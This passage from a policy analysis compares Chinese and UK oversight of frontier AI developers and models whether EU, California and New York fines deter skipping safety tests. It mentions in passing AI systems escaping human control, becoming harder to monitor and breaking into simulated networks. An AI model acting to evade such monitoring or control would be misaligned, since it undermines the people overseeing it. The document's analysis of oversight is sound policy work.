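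New binding rules have mostly dealt with other harms. The rules on AI companions require a security assessment when a service launches, changes significantly or passes one million registered users. The number of users is a sensible trigger for a rule about emotional dependence, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model could help with a weapon.

In July, the CAC published for comment a draft revision of the State Council's rules for internet services (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). The draft would increase the penalties without changing what they target. It would repeat the duty to assess services that can shape opinion and create a blacklist of serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or ban from the industry. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said this would stop offenders from starting again under a new company name (金羊网, *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见*,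 2026). Zhi's examples were rumours, paid commenters and data abuse.

China is preparing safety standards that cover AI from development to deployment, partly because of concern about AI escaping human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports that gives no timetable. These standards could apply to the unreleased models that the Interim Measures exempt, but only a law or regulation could add substantial fines.

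### Whether discretion makes the threat stronger

Vague rules can deter more than precise ones, because a company that doesn't know how much the regulator will tolerate has reason to stay well within the rules and can't budget for the penalty. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a developer can at least estimate what skipping a test would cost. In China, a developer that skips a test might get a phone call from the regulator, or it might be barred from adding new users for 18 months.

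The police inspections suggest that this works for content. Companies concentrate on stopping their models from producing prohibited content because regulators punish that most consistently. But the same finding shows the limits of discretion, because a threat changes behaviour only if the company can guess what will trigger it. Chinese regulators have given developers little reason to expect sanctions for failing to test for cyberattack or weapons capabilities.

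Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that the system is lenient by design. Zhang writes that China's rules on generative AI offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry's growth. This may, Zhang argues, give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk that regulation lags behind and accidents follow. The legal texts provide some support for this argument. Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, and the Cybersecurity Law expressly preserves the general rules that let regulators reduce or waive penalties.

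The 2026 campaign reports also treat large and small companies differently. They praise DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao by name for tightening their controls, while the offending apps are minor ones whose names the CAC partly masks. Leading companies aren't exempt, since Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI content. But labelling violations are easy to fix, so these sanctions don't show that the CAC would take a leading model offline during a technological race with the United States. The companies surely know how much the government wants them to succeed.

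Zhang's argument is therefore more convincing for dangerous capabilities than for content or personal data, where the state has punished large companies and might do so again. The CAC could close much of the gap without a new law, because it already decides which security assessments are good enough for a filing. If it added questions about cyberattacks and pathogens, a developer that failed them could lose access to the Chinese market. The test would still not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

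## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement without legal penalties

The UK government tests frontier models only when developers agree to share them, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but by early December 2026 the government had not committed to an AI bill. For a few weeks that autumn, the voluntary system partly broke down because the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

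### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister. The EU's evaluation unit had about a third as many staff in July, so the UK probably has more capacity to test models but far less power to obtain them.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator. A department can ask a company for a model or sign an agreement about testing. The government has signed such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they are not legally binding. Officials would need a statute to compel a company to take part, and Parliament has not passed one.

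The institute therefore cannot demand models or documents. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on developers' goodwill, so developers can decide which version of a model to send and how long the testers have it. If a developer withholds an alarming test result, British officials have no power similar to the European Commission's to fine it for an incomplete answer.

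The institute also cannot delay a release. If its testers found a serious danger the day before a launch, they could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could launch anyway and the institute could not fine it for doing so.

### UK regulators that can impose large fines

Three other British regulators can fine a company a share of its worldwide turnover, and AI developers can fall under all three.

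| Regulator | Maximum fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Failing to protect users from illegal content, or children from harmful content |
| Information Commissioner, under data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Misusing personal data or failing to secure it |
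| Competition and Markets Authority, under competition and consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover | Restricting competition or misleading consumers |

None of them enforces a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, because Parliament wrote each of these laws to deal with a different harm. The Online Safety Act requires risk assessments of what people may encounter on a service. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before risky uses of personal data, which have little to do with a model's ability to attack a power grid.

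The Competition and Markets Authority comes closest to being able to penalise developers over testing. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without going to court first. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion that falsely advertised its model as tested could in theory be fined up to £2 billion, but it would probably not be fined for skipping the same test if it made no claim about it. The authority would also have to show that the false claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions, which would be difficult if only specialists had read it.

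### Promised legislation since 2024

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Labour's election manifesto then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, also mentioned requirements for these developers, but no bill followed.

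By October 2025 ministers had moved away from the idea. When asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach may suit an AI tool that a bank uses to assess loans, but it does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone buys it.

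The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new products, including AI, in controlled environments (DLA Piper, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister cited that bill and the institute's work (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

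Ministers became more willing to legislate after the agent incidents. In early September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). His specific proposals were much more modest. The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect essential services from AI risks and to have near misses reported.

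The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* deals with the security of services such as energy, health and drinking water. Its effect on AI developers was unclear, so Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to find out whether it covered generative AI models.

In mid-October the government tabled a new clause. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they did not comply. Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it broadly enough that a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

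If Parliament enacted such a clause, the UK would have its first legal testing duty for frontier models. The duty would apply only to models linked to an essential service, so it might not cover one that a developer used only inside its own laboratory. The penalties could be substantial. When ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, its general maximum fine was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act.

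The clause did not satisfy the Commons committee. On 18 November, about a month after the clause appeared, the committee published a list of ten gaps in UK law. The gaps included no statutory powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a release.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that the institute's directors had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He set out four principles, which are human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. Verification might involve experts working inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objects that "principles are not laws". The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could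 outpace human control, calls for global action* that Burnham wants an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The UK has also relied on public promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea co-hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and be open about how they kept these promises.

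The companies could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but were supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as their "home governments". For most leading developers, that means the US government, so a company might fully keep this promise without giving the UK government any of these details.

Some companies missed the deadline for frameworks. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, when 20 companies had signed.

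The best-known complaint concerns Google, one of the original signatories, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one later. That August, a cross-party group of MPs and peers accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. More than 60 politicians signed, according to PauseAI UK (2026), the campaign group that coordinated the letter. Google, which had called the March version experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute was among those who had tested the model.

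The complaint was about publication, so it doesn't show that Google skipped its tests or refused the institute access. The commitments set no date for publishing a model's results, so it is debatable whether Google broke its promise. But "experimental" is a weak excuse for a model that the public could already use. The commitments also named no one to judge disputes, so the politicians had nobody to take their complaint to. Under California's SB 53, a similar three-week delay could now lead to a penalty.

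### Access to models in autumn 2026

When Anthropic brought out Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026, it had not given the institute the model to test. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

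The White House was at least part of the reason. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the request by saying "they're American companies".

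The Trump administration then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked for weeks with the developers and Washington to "retain access", and that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

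OpenAI has since let the institute test two models with their safeguards off, access that the European Commission might have to demand by formal decision. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real network could be harder to break into. Even so, the institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models.

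OpenAI had already released both models when the institute published these results, so the results are better evidence of how deep the institute's access was than of how early it came. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides evidence of early access to an Anthropic model. It describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had missed.

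Voluntary access therefore works well with companies that want to cooperate, as long as their own government does not object. Successful tests provide little evidence about a developer with something to hide, because that developer can decline to take part. The September episode suggests that even a willing developer may put a request from the US government ahead of an understanding with the UK government.

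### Why developers cooperate and why they might stop

Developers benefit from cooperating with the institute. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can fix before criminals find them. A government body's findings are also more credible than a company's own. Cooperation may also help developers avoid legislation, since ministers can cite the institute's work when asked for a law.

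These benefits could shrink. A developer a few weeks ahead of its rivals may not want to wait for test results. Some of the results will be embarrassing. If the institute publishes them, the developer may share less next time, but if the institute withholds them to protect its access, the public learns less. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

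Developers that never cooperated are a separate problem. The Commons committee notes that the most advanced models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. The institute can download and test those models without permission, but only after their public release.

### Arguments for and against statutory powers

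The committee argues for legislation on the grounds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The lack of guaranteed action is the most serious problem, because better access would not fix it. If the institute had judged GPT-6.2 Astra too dangerous to release and OpenAI had disagreed, OpenAI's view would have prevailed.

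A power to demand documents would also make it harder for companies to control what outsiders learn. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be justified, for example to protect security details, but a government cannot tell which ones without seeing the original.

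The main argument against new powers is that Britain depends on models from abroad. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. British companies that lose access to a new model also lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

This is a real drawback, but the figures don't show that a testing law would cause it. The UK had no such law and still missed or waited for 7% of releases, so something else must have caused those gaps and delays. Even the difference of four percentage points between the UK and the EU may come partly from European privacy or competition rules.

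Another objection is that legal powers could damage the institute's relationship with developers. An engineer may speak more openly to a researcher than to someone who can fine the company. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the powers to a separate regulator, with the institute as its technical adviser. The regulator would still need the institute's findings to bring a case, so developers would probably become somewhat more guarded.

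Existing regulators could also take on a larger role. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker praised the institute and supported a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a law would be easier to pass, but it would not change frontier testing unless one of those regulators also received the power to obtain models.

The most defensible first step is a narrow law that requires developers to provide models and documents on request, with a turnover-based fine for refusing. It would not need to settle the much harder question of when a model is too dangerous to release. But it might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic had made that model available only to a group of American organisations, so it could have argued that a British law on models sold in the UK did not apply.

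## How the penalties compare with what a developer gains by breaking the rules

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent sales projected over a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies earned $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every five minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is far larger, but equals only about 11 days of revenue. Whether either penalty deters a developer depends on what it gains from the breach and how likely it is to be fined.

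### When a fine deters

Economists usually analyse the choice to break a rule with a theory that Gary Becker published in 1968. His essay, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but different benefits and costs.

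For a developer that is thinking of skipping a test, let g be the gain, f the fine, and p the probability of being caught and made to pay. The developer skips the test if

g > p × f.

The expected penalty is the chance of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. A 10% chance of a $10 million fine is an expected penalty of $1 million, which deters a breach worth $900,000 to the developer but not one worth $2 million. The gain can be a saving as well as extra income. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the research that followed Becker, gives the example of a polluter that saves money by not buying control equipment.

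In this formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. Catching offenders costs the state money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so in the simplest version of the theory the cheapest policy is a very high fine with a low chance of being caught. Penalty caps rule out that policy for frontier AI. Once the fine is at its cap, a regulator can deter more only by catching more offenders, which takes staff.

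The lack of larger fines may matter less than it seems. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects behaviour more than its severity. Polinsky and Shavell also note that higher penalties can lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. A developer facing a larger fine would have more reason not to write down bad test results.

To decide how large a fine should be, Polinsky and Shavell start from the harm, h, and divide it by the probability of detection:

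f = h / p.

If a breach does $50 million of harm and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine should be $250 million. The expected fine is then $50 million, so companies will commit the breach only when they gain more than that. This prevents breaches that do more harm than the company gains and allows the rest.

Legislators who make a test compulsory presumably want developers to run it every time, which requires a fine above g / p. Full compliance seems the better aim here because society gains much less from an early release than the developer does. Much of what the developer earns by releasing early comes at the expense of its rivals.

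The ideal fine may exceed the legal cap or the offender's wealth. When it exceeds the offender's wealth, Polinsky and Shavell's best available fine takes everything the offender owns and still deters too little. For the leading developers, the legal cap is the lower limit. Anthropic, for example, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), about 1,000 times the largest fine the EU could impose on it this year.

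### The largest penalties for four developers

The EU's cap on a fine imposed in December 2026 depends on the developer's turnover in 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic's was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus, cited in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). Alphabet's revenue was about $403 billion and Meta's was about $201 billion, according to their annual accounts.

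| Regime | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, any breach by a model provider | $392 million | $138 million | $12.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York from January 2027, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York from January 2027, each later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
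| China, failing to file a public AI service | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| UK, refusing or skipping a test | None | None | None | None |

The Chinese figure is hypothetical because none of the four companies offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China. China's much larger fines for misusing personal data do not apply when a developer skips a test.

If the Commission can count the whole group's turnover, Alphabet's maximum EU fine is almost 90 times Anthropic's, mainly because of Alphabet's advertising revenue. California's $1 million penalty matters even less to Alphabet than to a specialist AI company, because Alphabet takes in that much roughly every 78 seconds.

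The largest possible fine, $392 million, would be painful for OpenAI but manageable. It would have added about 1% to the company's 2025 spending, which was $34 billion according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

The maximum EU fine also depends on how a developer accounts for revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion by OpenAI's method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. If revenue held at that rate for a full year, OpenAI's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion under its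 own method and $2.1 billion under Anthropic's.

### How growth weakens a cap based on last year's turnover

The EU's cap is 3% of the previous year's revenue, so if a developer's revenue triples in a year, the cap falls to 1% of current revenue. The leading developers have grown faster than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Nolan reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that pace Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, and its $138 million cap is 0.2% of that, or about 18 hours of revenue. OpenAI earns its $392 million cap in just under three days.

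The maximum fine therefore depends heavily on when the Commission makes its decision. Article 101 refers to "the preceding financial year" without specifying what it precedes. In EU competition law, the equivalent phrase means the year before the decision, and the Commission would probably interpret the AI Act the same way. If so, the cap on a fine imposed on Anthropic in January 2027 would be based on its 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. The cap would then be about $1.5 billion, up from $138 million a few weeks earlier.

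Slow proceedings could raise the maximum fine for a growing company. A developer that breaks the rules in 2026 and receives its fine in 2028 faces a cap based on 2027 turnover. The delay also lets the developer keep the money longer and gives it more time to argue that the offending model is obsolete.

A developer's revenue can also stop growing. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If its revenue stayed at that level throughout 2027, a maximum fine in 2028 would again equal 11 days of current revenue.

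### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions. A developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year, and its sales now run at $60 billion a year. By skipping a test, it can release a new model two weeks early. The new model adds 10% to its revenue. The developer's gain is

$60 billion × 10% × 2/52 ≈ $231 million.

The EU caps the fine at 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. The gain is about 38% of that, so the fine deters only if the developer thinks its chance of paying the full $600 million is higher than 38%.

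That standard is hard to meet because the Commission has to succeed at several stages. Suppose it has a 70% chance of discovering the skipped test, a 70% chance of proving at least negligence, and a 70% chance of defending the full fine in court. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance that the developer pays the full fine, which is too low to meet the standard.

The calculation also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. A fine of $200 million, a third of the cap, would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be fined. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the word "dissuasive" supports setting a fine above the developer's gain. But that gain isn't among the factors the Commission must consider under the article, and the developer's lawyers would stress "proportionate".

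In California, the attorney general would have to prove 231 violations to take away the gain. One release with three skipped assessments might produce three. The total could reach 231 only if a court counted each day of each skipped assessment as a separate violation, and that would take 77 days. In New York, it would take 78 violations, assuming that each one after the first carries the $3 million maximum.

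### Changing the assumptions

The 38% figure depends heavily on the numbers behind it. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Gain | EU cap | Chance of paying in full needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $231 million | $600 million | 38% |
| Release comes one week early | $115 million | $600 million | 19% |
| Release comes six weeks early | $692 million | $600 million | Impossible |
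| New model adds 20% to revenue | $462 million | $600 million | 77% |
| Half the extra revenue goes on extra costs | $115 million | $600 million | 19% |
| Last year's turnover was already $60 billion | $231 million | $1.8 billion | 13% |
| Cap is 6% of turnover | $231 million | $1.2 billion | 19% |

The last row uses the cap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Christoph contrasts with the AI Act's lower limit. Doubling the cap would make the fine more credible, and so would halving the time a developer can gain by skipping a test. Under the original assumptions, if the test takes longer than about five weeks, the developer gains more than $600 million by skipping it, and even a fine it is certain to pay can't deter it.

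Counting all the extra revenue as gain probably overstates what the developer gains, because serving more customers costs money. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, according to Nolan. At that margin, the developer in the example would gain only $35 million, and a 6% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset that gain.

But an average margin understates the profit on two weeks of extra sales, because salaries and research costs stay roughly the same. Much of the computing bill may also be fixed. Dina reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that about 80% of this either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of how much computing Anthropic uses. If a developer has already paid for the computers, it keeps most of what it earns by selling their capacity sooner.

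The gain could also outlast the two weeks. If an early release won customers worth an extra 1% of revenue for a year, the developer would earn another $600 million, and no fine under the cap would deter it. However, many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, so customers gained through a two-week lead may leave as easily when a rival catches up.

The same assumptions about timing and revenue give very different results for real companies. OpenAI, with revenue of $50 billion a year, would gain about $192 million from releasing two weeks early, so deterring it would take a 49% chance of the maximum fine. Anthropic would gain about $262 million, nearly twice its current cap on fines. That cap will probably rise to about $1.5 billion in January, and a 17% chance of the maximum fine would then be enough to deter it. If Alphabet stood to gain the same $262 million, a chance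 of about 2% would deter it.

### What testing costs

Skipping a test also saves the cost of running it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on 100 testing specialists and their computing power, and releases five models a year. Testing then costs $20 million per release. The developer in the example gains $231 million by avoiding a two-week delay, more than 11 times that amount. If it also saved the full cost of testing, its gain would rise to $251 million, and the chance of paying the penalty would have to be 42%, up from 38%, to deter it.

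Faster testing would therefore help compliance more than cheaper testing. In the example, cutting the delay from two weeks to one has the same effect on deterrence as doubling the EU's cap on fines. A developer can test early versions during training, so fewer tests remain when the model is finished. Regulators can help by deciding in advance which testing methods they will accept.

A bad result may be the most expensive part of testing. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer may need weeks to add safeguards and test again. A developer that expects such a result has much more to gain by skipping the test. In the table, a six-week delay makes the breach worth $692 million, which is more than the cap on the EU's fine. The fine may therefore be too small to make a developer with a dangerous model complete its tests, even if it is large enough for one with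 a safe model.

### Withdrawal orders compared with fines

An order to withdraw a model could cost the developer far more than a fine. Suppose 20% of its revenue, or $12 billion a year, comes from Europe. An order that stopped all those sales would cost it $1 billion a month in revenue. The loss would exceed the $231 million gain in about a week and the $600 million maximum fine in about 18 days. It has no cap, and it depends on current sales instead of last year's.

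This comparison assumes that the order stops every European sale. If the order covered only the new model, customers could go back to the previous one, and the developer would lose only the extra 10%, or $100 million a month. The order would then cancel the developer's gain after about ten weeks and cost as much as the maximum fine after six months. The real loss would probably fall between the two, because some customers would switch to a rival with a newer model.

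The threat of withdrawal also has to be believable. Withdrawing a model hurts the European businesses that use it, so the Commission has a reason to hold back. In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, the state should raise a fine to its limit before adding a prison sentence, because a fine moves money from the offender to the state while prison uses up resources. By the same reasoning, the Commission should prefer fines for breaches that a fine can deter and keep withdrawal for those where the developer's gain exceeds the maximum fine.

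An order that lasts only until the developer runs the missing test has another advantage over a fine for a past breach, because the developer can end its losses by complying. But even a quick order from the Commission would leave the developer free to sell the untested model outside Europe, in the other four-fifths of its market.

### Customers, staff and investors

The calculation so far counts only official penalties, but Becker's formula can include any loss from being caught, and losing customers could cost a developer more. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to Dina, which works out to more than $500 million each on average. Losing a customer of that size would cost several times the $138 million cap.

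Few customers would probably leave over a skipped test, though. A bank would worry about a model that leaks its data, but it has less reason to care whether the developer checked the model for help with biological weapons, since that danger mostly falls on other people. Concern for reputation is likely to deter developers from breaches that make the product worse for buyers, but frontier testing rules mainly address other kinds of breaches.

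Employees can report a missing test, which makes detection more likely, or resign over it, which adds to the harm to the developer. But many own shares in the company, so a scandal would reduce their own wealth.

Investors have the most money at stake. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A 1% fall from that level would cost shareholders $20 billion, about 145 times the current cap on its EU fines. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), and news of an investigation could make new investors demand a lower price.

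Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). US law lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement, which might include a false claim about safety testing. These buyers can generally recover only losses below the $83 offer price. The shares opened at $111.50, so they would have to fall by about a quarter from there before these claims were worth anything.

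The prospect of a higher share price can also encourage a developer to break the rules. If investors expect an early release to make Anthropic worth 1% more, its market value rises by $20 billion, which gives its managers a reason to hurry. A skipped test lowers the share price only if investors learn of it and think it will reduce future profits.

Some developers may also care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can generally choose a majority of the company's directors. Such a company might run a test even when skipping it would be more profitable.

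Competition limits how cautious a developer can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A careful developer loses customers when a rival skips a test and releases first. Penalties on the rival protect the careful developer from that loss, so even a developer that wants to test has reason to want those penalties enforced.

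### Harms larger than any company could pay for

A developer may also have to compensate people its model harms. This adds to the expected cost of skipping a test, and proof that the developer skipped it would help victims show negligence. Liability can also discourage testing, because a developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that private lawsuits work best when victims know who injured them. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI's agents, but the victims of a pathogen made with a chatbot's help might never learn that a chatbot was involved, let alone which one.

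Skipping a test usually raises the chance of harm rather than causing it directly. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, h can then stand for the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose skipping a test adds one chance in 10,000 of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the authorities catch one offender in five, the right fine is $500 million, which is below the $600 million cap in the worked example. If the added risk is one in 1,000, the right fine is $5 billion, more than eight times the cap. No one can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to know which fine is right.

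Liability after a disaster has a more basic limit, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit would cover less than 15% of $1 trillion in damages. Selling the rest of the business would raise little, since the disaster would probably have destroyed most of its value. A disaster ten times as large would cost the company no more, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

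Even the risk of losing the whole company may not deter a developer from skipping a test. For a company worth $2 trillion, one chance in 10,000 of losing everything is an expected loss of $200 million, less than the $231 million that the developer in the example gains by releasing two weeks early. A fine for the skipped test avoids part of this problem because the company owes it whether or not a disaster follows, and while it can still pay.

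## What fines and legal duties have changed in practice

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have paid a penalty for breaking a testing duty, so most of the evidence on whether fines change company behavior comes from other industries and other technology laws. Frontier developers did change what they publish as the new duties approached, which gives some idea of how they respond to the threat of enforcement.

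### Studies of corporate deterrence

Researchers have struggled to find evidence in real companies for the theory that larger expected fines deter more. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Punishment alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, deterred them only in some types of study. Combinations of measures had a more consistent effect.

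*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by largely the same team, found small effects. Across ten samples of companies, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Even if that correlation is real, punishment explains less than 1% of the variation in offending. For combined measures, the correlation was 0.114, which is statistically significant but explains only a little over 1% of the variation.

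The results for regulatory policy depend on the method. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large effect (0.87 standard deviations). Eighteen correlational studies found slightly more offending under stricter regulation, though the difference could be due to chance.

These studies may understate the effect of punishment. Regulators inspect and fine the worst offenders most, so a simple comparison can make an effective penalty look useless. But Simpson and colleagues also found that less rigorous designs tended to show deterrence, which suggests that weak studies may instead overstate the effect. In an evidence map, 3ie, which funds public policy research, rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues as low and in Simpson and colleagues as high. The criminologist John Braithwaite praised the later review as diligent but noted limits in the studies behind most of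 its tests (Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*).

Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend a mixture of interventions, similar to Braithwaite's theory of "responsive regulation", in which an agency starts with persuasion and escalates if that fails. The EU's AI Act fits this advice fairly well, since the AI Office can move from dialogue to information requests, evaluations and fines. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can only sue for a civil penalty.

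### When a small fine works like a price

A fine can also make a breach more common. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

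The six centres averaged eight late arrivals each per week before the fine and about 16 during the twelve weeks it was in place. The centres then dropped the fine, and the average over the last four weeks was almost 19. Lateness did not rise in the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might even have expelled their child. Once the centres announced a fine, parents concluded that this was the worst they had to fear, and abolishing it did not restore their uncertainty.

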